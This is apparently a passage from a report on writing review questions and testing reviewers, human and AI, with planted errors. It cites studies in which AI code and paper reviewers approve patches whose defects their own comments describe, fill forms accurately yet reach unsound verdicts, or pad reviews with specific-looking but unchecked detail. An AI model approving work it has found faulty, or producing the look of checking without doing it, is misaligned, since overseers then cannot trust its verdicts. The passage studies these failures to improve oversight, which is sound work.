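Copying the total therefore brought no consistent gain, and Mistral's improvement may not be real. With the longer form, 38 of its 288 answers were in the wrong format, and Ali kept the original choice for those. A third of the original choices were correct, and Mistral usually replaced those with worse ones, so about a dozen wrongly formatted answers in cases where the original choice was correct would account for the whole rise.

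In a later test, the reviewers could keep the original choice, replace it or refer it to someone else. Both models copied every required figure correctly, but Qwen kept 19 of 48 choices that broke the protected party's limit, and Mistral replaced all 48 choices that were already correct. An auditor who checked only the copied figures would have found no errors in either model's forms.

The reviewer could copy a total distance without checking anything, because the figure is only informative when compared with the other policies' totals, and the form did not ask for that comparison. The figures were also already in front of the model, so copying them added no new information. In Lijo's experiment, by contrast, the reviewer looked up a figure in a source that the draft might have misreported, and then only had to compare two numbers.

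Questions that require facts as answers have the same weakness. A reviewer of the Scope 2 brief could copy both table headings correctly and still approve the brief. The form's next question could be whether the two headings name the same method. Software could also compare the headings and block approval if the methods differ.

Ali tested a rule of this sort, in which a program let the reviewer replace a choice only if the recorded figures proved that the original broke the limit and the replacement did not. Each model had replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with wrong ones without the rule, but could replace none with it, because a correct choice never breaks the limit. Because an automatic comparison protects only against the faults its designer has defined, the rule also blocked every improvement to choices that were within the limit but not the best. In a second set of tasks, about choosing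 public projects, Qwen found the best option in about half of such cases and Mistral in nearly nine-tenths when they had broad authority to replace choices, but neither could do so under the rule.

Larger models would probably do better on these tasks, and choosing from a table differs from checking prose. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fill in a form accurately and reach an unsound verdict.

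### Describing a fault and approving it

A reviewer can even record the fault itself and still approve the work. In November 2026, for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models: Opus, the strongest, and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. Their effort setting controls how much work the models do before answering, including reasoning and running commands.

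Each model reviewed the same 90 patches (small code changes) at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the patches to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a standard set of tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models saw the problem report and the code, and could write and run their own tests.

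| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
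| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

More effort mainly improved sensitivity. At high effort, Opus caught 12 more wrong patches than at low effort without rejecting more of the correct ones, which raised *d′* from about 1.1 to 1.7. The low-to-high difference was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku but narrowly missed significance for Sonnet. Opus made nearly all of its gain by medium effort. Each additional wrong patch it caught cost 41 cents going from low to medium effort and $2.30 going from medium to high.

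Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, so this kind of review is a poor substitute for testing the code, though it is a useful filter for the price. In the public records the patches came from, about one in six Django patches that passed the standard tests was wrong. At that rate, Opus at medium effort would cut the wrong patches that get through from about 17 to 8 in every 100, reject about 5 correct ones and cost less than $10.

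At low effort, Opus produced no reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it approved the patch in all 18. These approvals looked like rubber stamps, but 12 of the 18 patches were correct, compared with 21 of the 52 other patches it approved at low effort. Opus may have skipped the reasoning mostly on easy patches. A log that shows little work is therefore weak evidence that a particular approval was wrong.

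In other cases the reviewer evidently saw the problem. Across all models and settings, reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those approvals their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. On a form with separate fields for comments and a verdict, the two would contradict each other, and an organisation that reads only the verdicts would miss those findings.

A more charitable explanation is that the reviewers may have noticed the incorrect behaviour and reasonably treated it as outside the task. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. An AI model that later classified the patches judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong ones, the problem report did not require the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically significant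 for any model. No person verified this classification, so the true miss rate remains uncertain.

Opus also approved more wrong patches when it could reproduce the official fix from its training. Shen and colleagues tested this by asking it to write each fix from the problem report alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 27% when it could reproduce only part. It may have approved patches that resembled the memorized fix without testing them. But the problems whose fixes it could reproduce may also have been harder to review.

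Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses this kind of review. The finding that no setting was a reliable gate does not favor that software.

### Reviewing one criterion at a time

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence used an AI system to write one review for each of 22,977 submitted papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a test of it. The system used separate review instructions for different aspects of a paper, rather than one instruction for the whole paper. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then combined its notes into one review, criticised that review and revised it.

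A language model planted 783 errors in published papers, and each error fell under one of the five criteria. The table shows how many GPT-5 caught with a single instruction to review the paper, in the stage that covered that error's criterion, and in the final review.

| Type of error | One general instruction | Stage for that criterion | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
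| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The stages had other advantages besides narrower instructions. Most could use notes from earlier stages, two could run code, and one could search the web. The story stage, which came first and had none of these aids, showed the largest gain, 31 percentage points. This is the best sign in the data that a narrow assignment helps by itself. The correctness stage could run code, but its gain of 8 points was not statistically significant.

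Each stage caught more errors of its own type than any other stage did, whereas in the experiment with students, those reading as users, testers or designers found similar faults. The instructions may have been more distinct here, or a model may keep to its assignment more strictly than a person does.

The final review omitted some significance errors that the relevant stage had found, just as the software inspectors' meetings left out faults that a member had already noticed. An organisation that has an AI model summarise several reviews should keep the original reviews.

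Biswas and colleagues measured only how many planted errors each method caught, so a method that raised more objections of every kind would also have scored well. In their survey about the real reviews, authors and human reviewers considered the AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor points. Some of the planted errors were also not serious, and two people who examined 35 of them agreed on only 22 as faults that a reviewer should report.

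### Adding a second model

Another option is to have a different model review the draft, in the hope that it will catch errors the first model misses. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the material and then, in a new conversation, found 56 of the 150 planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found, so the two reviews together found 85 (57%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (43%).

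The mixed pair did better in the comparison, but that may be only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, one review by each model found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude did reviewing its own work.

The scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found. A program matched each objection to the planted errors partly by keywords in Korean, the language of the material, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Claude's results also varied widely, with 56, 37 and 29 errors found in three rounds. Song reports the comparison from the first round, which was Claude's best.

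A second model can also raise false alarms. Of the other models' objections that matched no planted error, about 9% seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge, and most of these claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer that had to cite the relevant documentation would be less likely to make this mistake.

### Reviews that look specific

A language model can produce section numbers, technical terms and detailed requests whether or not it has found a fault. A specific-looking answer is therefore weaker evidence of checking from an AI reviewer than from a person, because a model can invent such detail with almost none of the effort a person would need.

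*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate 3,563 reviews of machine-learning papers on qualities such as the specificity of their evidence. The 101 AI-written reviews averaged 3.50 out of 5 for reasoning, compared with 2.86 for human reviews from three conferences in 2025. Differences in length and venue explained 74% of the gap. The AI reviews were longer, and longer reviews scored higher whoever wrote them.

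The judge tagged 45% of the AI reviews with "checklist inflation", which suggests that many were padded with routine requests. But it tagged human reviews this way more often, so padding isn't unique to AI. The AI reviews came from a public showcase that may contain only good examples, and they covered different papers from the human reviews.

Chen and colleagues also tried to separate substance from style. For each of 35 papers, a model wrote two reviews of equal length with similar amounts of specific detail. One focused on a particular fault that someone could check, and the other made superficial requests. The judge scored the first type higher in 33 of the 35 pairs. This result is encouraging, but models from the same family wrote and scored the reviews, and nobody established that the faults were real. The ratings also depend heavily on the judge. An older and a newer version of Claude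 gave the same overall label to only a third of the reviews that both rated.

The judge never saw the papers, so it could not tell whether a review's details were true. A review that cited a nonexistent table could score well for specific evidence. The study also did not measure how often AI reviewers reuse a template. Researchers could test this by attaching each objection to a different paper and checking whether it still seemed to fit.

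An organisation can often check an AI reviewer's work more directly. Lijo's lookup tool recorded which lines of the accounts the model had opened, regardless of what it wrote in its review. A similar log for the Scope 2 brief would show whether the reviewer had opened both tables, but not whether it had compared their headings.

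## Writing a set of review questions and testing it with planted errors

A reviewer can catch the false 12% fall in the Scope 2 brief only by opening both of the company's tables and comparing their headings. The table compares questions that send the reviewer to the company's report with weaker ones that they could answer from the brief alone.

| Topic | Weak wording | Strong wording | Right answer for the brief |
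|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Are the figures properly referenced? | Open the company's report. Which table and row contain each figure? | Two different tables |
| Definition | Are the figures consistent? | Copy the heading above each figure. Do both headings name the same method? | "Location-based" and "market-based"; no |
| Calculation | Is the percentage correct? | Take both years' totals from one table. Which method does it use, and what is the change? | Location-based, a rise of 2% |
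| Omission | Is anything missing? | List every Scope 2 total the company reports for these two years. Which ones does the brief leave out? | Last year's location-based total and the earlier year's market-based total |
| Anything else | Any other comments? | What could make this comparison misleading that no question above covers? | Depends on the company |

A reviewer can truthfully answer "yes" to the weak calculation question, because 44,000 is 12% less than 50,000. The strong question makes the reviewer recalculate the change from the company's own table, and the result contradicts the brief. If a form has room for only one question about each trend, the strong calculation question is probably the best choice, since it covers the source, the method and the arithmetic.

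The last question is for problems that nobody thought of when writing the form. For example, the company might have sold a factory between the two years, so the totals cover different sites.

The form should block approval if the headings name different methods or if the recalculated change differs from the one in the brief. Otherwise a reviewer can record evidence of a fault and still approve the brief, as some AI reviewers did.

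### The evidence behind each rule

These wordings follow five rules, and only some of them have experimental support.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something that is not in the draft | Lijo's AI reviewer corrected the error whenever it opened the line that exposed it | Tested on one AI model, only reasoned for people |
| Ask for an answer that someone can compare with a known one | Ali's AI reviewers copied figures correctly but still chose badly | Only reasoned |
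| Make approving and objecting equal work | Beck and colleagues found fewer objections when objecting took more work | Harm from unequal work tested, benefit of equal work only reasoned |
| Tell the reviewer where to look | Reading procedures beat a generic checklist in Porter and colleagues' experiment, but not in a later one | Tested on people, with mixed results |
| Include one open question | Auditors with a standard checklist rated a real fraud as less risky | Only reasoned |

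Every verdict should take the reviewer the same amount of work, so the form requires the same facts for each one, allows "cannot confirm" as an answer, and leaves corrections as a separate job.

The omission question needs to do more than ask reviewers to look for gaps in general. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing.

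The strong wording asks for the list first because a reader can't see a missing sentence but can notice that a list from the source has four totals and the brief has two. This wording may help AI reviewers less than people, since Litvak cites a benchmark on which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

### Ways of answering without checking

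If the draft already names its tables and methods, reviewers can copy the names into their answers. To make this harder, the person who runs the form can also ask for a neighbouring entry in the company's table, such as the figure in the row below, and choose a different row for each draft. This figure only shows that somebody opened the table, so one per brief is enough.

A reviewer can also give the form and the company's report to a second AI system and paste in its answers. AI-text detectors are unlikely to reveal this. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors on research abstracts. They flagged between 38% and 80% of human-written abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, depending on the detector and the period. They recognised fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that a tool had reworked to sound human. An answer as short as "market-based" gives a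 detector even less text to analyse.

Pasting in answers from a second AI system does less harm with factual questions than with requests for an opinion. If the second system reads both headings correctly, the mismatch still shows on the form, whereas a pasted "The figures appear accurate and well supported" reveals nothing. But the second system may invent a table number, and the person who signs still hasn't done the checking that readers assume the signature certifies. A manager can find invented answers by picking a few forms at random and opening the tables they name.

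Stock phrases such as "per annual report" are easier to find, because a program can count how often each reviewer repeats an answer. Some repetition is legitimate, since most companies' tables do say "location-based". Approval counts need the same caution. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because, if only 2% of drafts are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them.

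Reviewers may also evade questions because they have too much to do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving work and reporting the same throughput, so the institution seems to function normally. Some approve or reject in batches, while others judge a submission by who sent it. If stock phrases spread through a whole team at once, removing questions will probably help more than reprimanding people.

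### Comparing two versions of a form

A team can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting the errors itself, because it then knows where each one is. Suppose a team has written two versions of a form, version A with the weak wordings and version B with the strong ones. It plants one error in each of 40 drafts and randomly assigns each reviewer to a version. Both groups see the same drafts, and nobody sees a draft twice.

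| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Review time per draft | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Review time for 100 drafts | 600 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Faults left, if 10 of the 100 drafts are faulty | 4 | 2 |
| Faults found per reviewer-hour | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Version B caught 20 percentage points more, but luck plays a large part in a test of this size. The standard error of the difference is

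√(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.8 × 0.2/40) = 0.10

or 10 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0 to 40 points. B might be hardly better than A, or it might catch twice as large an extra share as the test suggests.

If B's true advantage is 20 points, a test with 40 planted errors per version has about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. With 80 per version, the chance rises to about 80%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way takes about 154 per version. These figures assume that every result is independent. If only five people used each version, one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference, so the team needs many reviewers as well as many errors.

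### Which measure suits which deadline

For 100 ordinary drafts, version B takes 300 more minutes and prevents two faults from escaping, or 150 minutes per fault prevented. Lijo calls such a figure the break-even defect cost. B is worth the time if dealing with an escaped fault later takes over 150 minutes longer than repairing it during review.

This estimate is as uncertain as the catch rates. Preventing each fault would take 75 minutes if B's advantage were 40 points, and 6,000 minutes if it were half a point. A team that loses several days to each escaped fault can choose B with some confidence, but a team that loses only three hours needs a larger test.

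Cost per prevented fault is the right measure when a team can add reviewer time or postpone some drafts. When it can do neither, faults found per hour matters more. Suppose that all 100 drafts must go out today and the team has ten reviewer-hours. Version A covers every draft, and 4 faults escape. Version B catches a larger share of the faults in the drafts it covers, but it covers only 67. About 1.3 faults escape from those and 3.3 from the 33 unread drafts, or 4.7 in total, so Version A does better.

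If the 33 unread drafts can wait until tomorrow, B is better, because the drafts that go out today have an escape rate of 2%, compared with 4% under A.

Faults found per hour rewards haste, so it is a sensible target only when reviewers would otherwise run out of time. A one-minute glance that caught 20% of faults would find 1.2 per hour, twice as many as version A, but would miss 8 faulty drafts in every 100. A team that finishes early should use a slower form.

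### Sound drafts and false alarms

The test also needs sound drafts, so that the team can count false alarms. Suppose each group also reviews 60 sound drafts, and reviewers wrongly flag 3 (5%) with version A and 9 (15%) with version B. Sensitivity (*d′*) is then about 1.9 for both, so B has only lowered reviewers' threshold for flagging a draft. In 100 ordinary drafts, B would cause nine more false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to settle, the time spent per prevented fault rises from 150 to 195 minutes.

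Someone has to check the sound drafts carefully beforehand, since an apparent false alarm may be a real fault that the tester missed. Litvak did not count false alarms because the original papers had flaws of their own that nobody had assessed. The best system caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Without a count of false alarms, it is hard to tell whether the best system reviews better or just comments more.

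*To Err Is Human* (2025) dealt with this problem by testing an AI checker in two ways. The researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the checker caught 60% of them. The researchers also examined all 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 published papers and found that 263 (83%) were genuine. A team testing a form can similarly have an expert judge whether each objection that doesn't match a planted error is correct.

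### Errors that are too easy to find

The catch rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. AI models caught nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak had to make subtler ones, partly by deleting text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied the difficulty and found that most reviewers caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. An 80% catch rate therefore means little unless one knows how hard the errors were. A team can compare two forms only if it tests both with the same errors, or with equally hard ones.

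An experiment on code suggests that results from planted errors can be almost worthless for predicting how well a reviewer will catch real ones. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, scored AI reviewers from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of bugs they found with the share of their objections that were right. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on bugs from real projects.

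Much of this gap probably has other causes. The changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. A program also created the answer key for the real bugs by marking the lines changed in the eventual fix as the bug's location, although fixes often included reformatting and unrelated edits. On a separate set of 50 real code changes, where people had chosen the faults a reviewer should report, the same model scored 0.36. It still did better on planted bugs, but by a much smaller margin.

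The best models for planted errors are the organisation's own past mistakes, such as those in correction notices and client complaints, though these may be scarce. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI system made no mistakes in 140 briefs. A team in that position has to invent errors, and should report the catch rate for each type separately. For example, Version B's 32 catches could be all 20 swapped digits but only 12 of 20 mixed definitions. The form would then still need work on mixed definitions, the kind of fault in the Scope 2 brief.

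### When faults are rare

In the test, 40 of the 100 drafts were faulty, but in ordinary work perhaps 10 in 100 are. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with people searching for objects in pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the searchers' miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

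Later studies have confirmed the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The rise in the threshold was large, although smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, possibly because some small studies with weak results were never published. Radiologists and baggage screeners did not clearly differ from novices.

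These experiments involved pictures, and the effect may be weaker or stronger when people review text. If the effect applies, reviewers using either version of the form will catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use than in the test. For example, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would lower the catch rate from 60% to about 40% with A and from 80% to about 63% with B. The gap between them would hardly change, so a test full of errors may still identify the better form while exaggerating how well both work.

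Questions that require a lookup might be less vulnerable, because a reviewer has to copy both headings whether or not they expect a fault. They may also be less vulnerable if the cause is inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A form that requires a new fact for each figure gives a reviewer's mind less opportunity to wander, but nobody has tested this.

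Making people work more slowly does not seem to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms.

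A team can avoid the problem by planting errors at a realistic rate in live work, but the test then takes much longer. If one draft in 20 has a planted error, a team needs 800 drafts to collect 40 results for each version.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have planted errors in live work for many years. Real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener finds out immediately afterwards that the threat was artificial.

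*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under a European Union regulation, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again if their catch rate for projected threats falls below a minimum. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

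Screeners probably catch a smaller share of real threats than of projected ones. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to float or to pass through other objects. Others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had projected the weapon onto a bag. The catch rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

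Similar clues can give away a planted error in a draft. A tester may type "44000" where the AI system would have written "44,000", or leave an edit in the document's history. Before using a set of planted errors, the team could show the drafts, without the source, to a few people and ask them to guess where the errors are. If they guess much better than chance, reviewers can also find the errors without checking the source.

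A small number of planted errors is not enough to judge any one reviewer reliably. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. Requiring everyone who scores that low to retrain would penalise many reviewers who were unlucky.

### What reviewers learn from planted errors

Planting errors regularly may make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that appeared rarely. In some blocks, the researchers added trials that always contained a target and told students where the target was after each of these trials. In one experiment with 32 students, they found 76% of the ordinary targets in those blocks, compared with 68% in blocks without the added trials, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

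But the students improved only on the kinds of target the researchers had planted. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, and when all the extra trials contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking may explain why, since it showed that at the start of each search, students looked more often at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most.

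If the same applies to text, reviewers who keep meeting swapped digits will look for swapped digits, and their scores will rise even if they catch no more mixed definitions than before. A team should therefore plant many kinds of error, including some omissions, and keep changing them. It could also hold back one kind for an occasional test, to find out whether reviewers have improved in general or only at finding the kinds of error usually planted.

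How a team gives feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more in studies where people learned after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of these messages confirm that there was nothing to find. This suggests telling reviewers the result after each planted error but not after every sound draft.

### Removing every planted error

A planted error is in the document itself and can reach a client, whereas a projected bomb exists only on the screener's screen. If one draft in 20 contains a planted error and reviewers using version B catch 80% of them, they will approve one draft in every 100 with a planted error still in it. Two natural errors per 100 drafts already escape, so this would raise the total to three.

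The safest method is to plant the error in a separate copy and never release that copy. The tester records each draft, the altered passage and the original wording in a register. When the reviewer submits a verdict, the system reveals the error, and someone transfers the reviewer's other corrections to the clean version. The clean version is released only after a second person has compared it with the register.

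The reviewer's corrections need checking first, because a reviewer who missed the planted error may have edited other sentences to agree with it. For example, if the tester changed a rise into a fall, the reviewer might have rewritten the headline to announce the fall. Restoring the original figure would then leave the headline false.
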